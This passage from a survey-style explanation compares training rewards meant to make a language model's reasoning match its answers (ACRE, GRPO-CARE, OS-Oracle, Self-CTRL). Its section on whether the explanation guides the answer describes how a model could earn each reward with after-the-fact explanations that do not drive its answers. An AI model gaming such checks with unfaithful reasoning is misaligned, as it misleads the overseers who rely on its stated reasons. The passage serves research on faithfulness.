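Wang and colleagues' remedy is to judge each thought by several answers. If a thought leads to the correct answer 80% of the time, its score has a standard deviation of 0.4 when based on one answer and 0.2 when averaged over four. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 62.5% after training with four thoughts and one answer each, and 70.6% with four answers each. Sixteen thoughts with one answer each gave 65.1% and took longer. These results measure accuracy, so they do not establish that the reasoning and the answers agreed more often.

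### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, also takes a second answer from the same reasoning. The model first writes its reasoning and answers a multiple-choice question. A program then shuffles the options, and the model answers again, given its original reasoning. If that reasoning identifies an option, the model should pick the same one wherever it now appears.

ACRE adds a bonus to the usual reward. The table shows the values that worked best. It assumes that a correct first answer earns 1 and leaves out the rewards for format and length.

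| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Usual reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| correct | wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| wrong | correct | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wrong | the same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| wrong | a different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the first answer is correct, giving the same answer again adds only 0.1 to the reward. The larger change is for wrong first answers, which still receive 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the correct option after the options are shuffled. This avoids penalizing good reasoning for a mistake at the last step, which was the more common kind of mismatch in Video-R1-7B.

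The results below are percentages.

| Training | MMVU: same answer after shuffling | MMVU: judged consistent | MMVU: accuracy | MathVista: judged consistent | MathVista: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning only | 31.4 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 85.2 | 68.0 |
| Finetuning, then GRPO | 49.8 | 79.7 | 60.8 | 81.3 | 70.4 |
| Finetuning, then ACRE | 74.6 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 87.5 | 71.5 |

In a comparison on video questions, ACRE raised both accuracy and judged consistency relative to GRPO, but took 24% more training time. On MMVU, judged consistency was only half a point higher with ACRE than with finetuning alone, so ACRE's gain there was mostly a recovery of the consistency lost under GRPO.

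Huang and colleagues also varied the bonuses and measured accuracy on MMVU. When one correct answer out of two earned the full bonus of 1.0, so that agreement on the correct option added nothing, accuracy was 64.5%, or 3.7 points above GRPO. The total gain was 4.8 points, so most of it seems to come from the second chance and not from rewarding agreement. Reducing the bonus for one correct answer to 0.8 or 0.7 lowered accuracy to about 64%. Removing the bonus for repeating a wrong answer gave 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 gave 62.9%. The differences between settings are small, and Huang and colleagues tuned the bonuses on a benchmark they also used for the main results, so the best setting may look slightly better than it is.

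The shuffling test can fail a model whose answer follows its reasoning. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, the finetuned model kept its answer only 5.9% of the time, far less than random guessing among a few options would produce. Huang and colleagues explain that its reasoning often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, (C) is a different option, so a model that follows this reasoning and picks (C) fails the test. ACRE therefore also teaches the model to refer to options by their content. This makes the reasoning more useful to a reader, but that is separate from making the answer follow the reasoning. Even after ACRE, the model kept its answer only 17.3% of the time on TempCompass and 29.6% on VideoMME.

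### Asking a reference model how well the reasoning predicts the answer

GRPO-CARE uses probabilities in place of a second answer. It scores a group of responses as follows:

1. It keeps the responses with correct answers.
2. A reference model reads the question, the video and the reasoning, and assigns a probability to the answer that followed. If the answer has several tokens, the method averages their probabilities. It caps the result at 0.95 so that the model gains nothing by pushing it higher.
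3. Each response whose probability is at least the group's average, minus a margin of 0.01, receives a bonus of 0.5.

The reference model is a slowly changing copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current model's. GRPO-CARE also drops the KL penalty.

For example, if three correct responses have probabilities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40, the cap lowers the first to 0.95. The average is then 0.75 and the threshold 0.74, so the first two receive the bonus. The reference model can also see the video, so a high probability might only mean that the question is easy. Comparing responses to the same question mostly removes this problem, because only the reasoning differs. But reasoning that states the answer early and often will also score well, even if it gives no grounds for the answer.

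Chen and colleagues compared the full method with several alternatives. The three accuracy columns cover familiar kitchens, new kitchens, and new places with new kinds of tasks.

| Training | Familiar | New kitchens | New tasks | Judged consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Separate KL penalties for reasoning and answer | 54.8% | 54.9% | 47.5% | 76.8% |
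| Reference model answers again from the reasoning | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised judged consistency by 24.5 points and accuracy on new tasks by 6.7 points. Removing the KL penalty accounts for 12.1 and 4.6 of those points, respectively. The version with separate penalties had no consistency reward and still reached 76.8%. This supports the view that the usual penalty restrains the reasoning too much.

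A higher consistency rate does not guarantee better answers. In the most consistent version, the reference model wrote a new answer after the reasoning, and the response earned a bonus if that answer was correct. Judged consistency rose to 86.4%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no consistency reward and no penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noise from sampling a new answer.

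The gain in accuracy may also depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues tried GRPO-CARE on predicting the path of a robot arm, it performed about as well as plain GRPO, slightly better on two of the four error measures and slightly worse on the other two.

### Comparing the verdict in the reasons with the stated judgement

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check the actions of AI agents that operate computers. The model receives the task, a screenshot and the proposed action, gives its reasons, and then judges the action with "Yes" or "No". During reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model sometimes gave reasons that supported the action but then rejected it.

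To discourage reasons that contradict the stated verdict, Wu and colleagues count the expressions in the reasons that favour the action, such as "relevant" or "valid", and those that oppose it, such as "incorrect" or "error". The larger count gives the implied verdict. If the counts are equal, a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, is used to infer the verdict from the reasons. The response earns a consistency reward of 1 if the implied verdict matches the stated one. This reward has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.05 for format.

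With that small weight, consistency on 738 test cases rose from 90.51% to 99.59%, while accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%. Mismatches dropped from 70 to 3, and six more judgements were wrong. The finished model's accuracy is 68.02% in the paper's main results, so a difference of six cases is probably within the variation between training runs.

Wu and colleagues calculated the consistency rate with the same rule that gave the reward. The model may have learned to make its reasons support its judgement, or only to choose expressions from the right list. A reason such as "the page loads without an error" favours the action but contains a word from the negative list, and a model can avoid such wording without reasoning any better. A separate judge or people reading the responses could tell these possibilities apart.

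None of these three rewards depends on the steps of the reasoning. The reasoning about the telescopic door had faulty steps but would still have earned a reward based only on its last line. Jia and colleagues address this with a checklist for each problem. A language model compares several of the trained model's own correct solutions and lists the steps they share. A judge then rewards each new response for the share of listed steps it contains, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. They obtained checklists for 67% of their 38,870 training problems, with an average of 3.5 steps. A checklist favours the route most successful solutions take, so it could penalise an unusual but valid argument. It could also include a mistake that the solutions share.

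### Training the explanations themselves

The rewards above compare an explanation with the answer in the same response. Other methods compare it with the model's behaviour outside that response, so they train for consistency across examples or for faithfulness.

In 2024, Chen, Singh and colleagues used explanation-consistency finetuning to train models on synthetic examples whose explanations agreed with the answers to related questions. Consistency across related questions improved by 10.0% on the datasets used for training and by 4.5% on unseen datasets. Both gains are relative, so a 10.0% gain would raise a rate of 60% to 66%. The smaller gain on unseen datasets suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to the training questions. The models predate 2025, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

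Preference training on feature attributions, an approach from 2025, aims more directly at faithfulness. An attribution method estimates how much each word in the input affected the answer, for example by removing the word and running the model again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whichever of two explanations for the same answer cites the more influential words. If "outdoor" had the largest effect on the label for the orange seller, training would favour an explanation about the outdoor market over one about the oranges. The explanation has to match something in the model's behaviour, not only seem convincing to a judge. But an explanation can cite the right word and still misdescribe its role, and the attributions are estimates.

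In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model's general statements about itself to match what it does. The "self-consistency" in their title refers to this match, not to voting. The model answers two prompts, one asking how it handles a type of request and the other making a request of that type. It sees neither response while writing the other. A scoring function then rates how well the description predicts the behaviour.

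Training can fix a mismatch between a model's explanation and its behaviour by changing either one. In explanation training, the model generates several descriptions of itself and is rewarded for how well each one matches its most probable behaviour. In behaviour training, the model's description stays fixed and the model learns to act on it.

One experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and probability of heads. Pres and colleagues first trained the model to produce sequences of flips for these coins. For 50 of them, they also taught it to state the probability. Explanation training then used 40 of the other coins, and the remaining ten served as a test. If the model produces $h$ heads in $n$ flips and states a probability of $b$, the score is

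$$h \log b + (n - h)\log(1 - b).$$

The score is highest when $b = h/n$. For seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 gives −6.11 and stating 0.5 gives −6.93, using natural logarithms. Better wording doesn't raise the score, so the model has to state the right number to maximize it.

Before explanation training, the model could produce the right flips for the 40 coins but could not state their probabilities. The $R^2$ between its stated probabilities and its own flips was −0.23, which is worse than if it had always stated the average. Training raised this to 0.65, and raised the $R^2$ against the true probabilities from −0.40 to 0.60. On the ten test coins, the trained model scored 0.64 against its own flips and 0.63 against the true probabilities. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62 and 0.69 on the same two measures. The test was small, but the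 result suggests that the model learned something general about reporting its own behaviour.

The other experiment used requests that a model might refuse, such as one for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would generate an explanation that it did not respond to requests involving discrimination, and then comply with this one. Deciding whether a response follows a rule in ordinary language takes judgement, so Pres and colleagues used the same model as a jury whose members followed different ethical theories. A vague rule should divide the jury more than a precise one.

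After explanation training, a separate auditor model that predicted refusals from the stated rules scored 92%, up from 36%. Behaviour training reduced the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests. The auditor's score is hard to interpret without a baseline like the one in Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain, because an auditor that always predicted the model's most common response might also score well.

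### Whether the explanation guides the answer

The main objection to rewarding consistency is that a model may learn to write explanations that satisfy the judge, while it still chooses its answers in some other way. Suppose a model picks "contradiction" for the orange seller from the premise and hypothesis alone, and then writes an explanation to fit. It would do well under each of the three consistency rewards:

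- ACRE gives the maximum reward, because the model picks the correct option again after shuffling. It would do so whatever its reasoning said.
- In GRPO-CARE, a reference model that also ignores the reasoning assigns every correct response the same probability. They all pass the threshold and receive the bonus.
- The rule in *OS-Oracle* reads only the reasons and the judgement, so it cannot detect what produced either of them.

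A model could therefore earn all of these rewards with explanations that don't affect its answers. The trained models may not behave this way, though. When the answer is hard to find without working through the steps, writing useful reasoning is probably the easier way to earn the reward.

One way to look for this problem is to check whether the gains carry over to a measure that training did not use.

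| Method | Measure close to the reward | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE, compared with GRPO | Same answer after shuffling: 49.8% to 74.6% | GPT-4o-mini's verdict: 79.7% to 82.8% |
| GRPO-CARE, compared with GRPO | – | GPT-4.1's verdict: 57.9% to 82.4% |
| *OS-Oracle*, compared with GRPO | Word lists: 90.51% to 99.59% | – |
| Self-CTRL, before and after training | – | Auditor's predictions: 36% to 92% |

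ACRE's gain on MMVU shrinks from about 25 points to 3 on the separate measure. The two measures use different scales, but much of what the model learned from ACRE was probably specific to shuffled options. GRPO-CARE's gain on a separate judge is large, though half of it came from dropping the penalty. Both judges read only the text, so these results measure entailment consistency, not faithfulness. The auditor's test is closer to what a user needs because it checks predictions against the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the stated rule caused that behaviour.

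Huang and colleagues plotted how much the model attended to each part of its context while writing its answer to a single video question. After training with GRPO, much of the attention went to the general instructions. After training with ACRE, more went to the answer options and the reasoning. This shift would be expected if the answer depended more on the reasoning, but it is one example, and a model can attend to text that does not change its answer.

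Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested the internal connection directly, using small models and no reinforcement learning. Their models write an explanation and then a claim that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. During training, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations over the explanation and tries to predict the program's verdict. The total loss is

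$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{claim}} L_{\mathrm{claim}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{cons}} L_{\mathrm{cons}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $L_{\mathrm{claim}}$ applies to the claim, and $L_{\mathrm{cons}}$ is the classifier's error. The last term pushes the model to store the verdict in its activations while it writes the explanation.

In an artificial task, a model trained without this term always made the correct claim, but the classifier could identify the verdict from its explanation only 4.69% of the time. With the term, and with the classifier given only the explanation, both figures were 100%. Ananthula and Kumarappan then replaced the activations over the explanation with those from another example. The claim changed accordingly in 73% to 89% of cases in models trained with the term, compared with 31% without it. This is direct evidence that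 training can make an answer depend more on the model's activations over the explanation.

The training did not ensure that the words of the explanation were right. When the models explained computer code, the match between activations and verdicts reached 98.6% and the structured claims were correct, but the fluent text around them described unrelated algorithms. The same happened with GPT-2, which had learned to write English before this training, so the small size of the other models was not the only cause.

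This failure is the reverse of the one in the objection, where training on a judge's verdict can produce text that supports the answer without any internal connection to it. Training on activations can create that internal connection while the text is wrong. The result shows that success on one kind of check is weak evidence of success on the other. It does not show that judge-based rewards fail in the same way, because a judge would have noticed the unrelated algorithms.

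Restricting the model's access to the input when it answers is not a complete solution either. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe a version in which the claim can draw only on the explanation and not on the original input. But the model has access to the input when it computes the activations over the explanation, so they can still carry information that isn't in the explanation's text. A stricter test would pass only that text to a fresh copy of the model.

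### Images, video and text prompts

The three consistency rewards and the checklists were all tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that interprets images and video. Such a model can use the image again when it answers, so it can easily answer without relying on its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues think the problem is worse for these models than for text-only models, whose reasoning and answers, they believe, improve more closely together during reinforcement learning. The 57.9% rate is therefore a poor estimate for text-only models.

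The cause of the mismatches seems more general than their rates. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response for text as well as video, and a premise and hypothesis, like a video, remain in the context when the model writes its label. All three rewards could be applied to text with little change. For natural language inference, the three labels could be listed as options and shuffled. *Self-CTRL* and *Decodable but Not Faithful* did use text, but the coins and the small models are far from ordinary use.

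None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to match its explanations to its answers still does so when the prompt contains mismatched examples, or copies the mismatch instead. Researchers could find out by repeating the swapping experiments on a model before and after consistency training. They could easily measure sampling mismatch at the same time. ACRE and GRPO-CARE both favour reasoning after which the correct answer is highly probable, so random sampling should change the answer less often, but neither paper reports whether it does.
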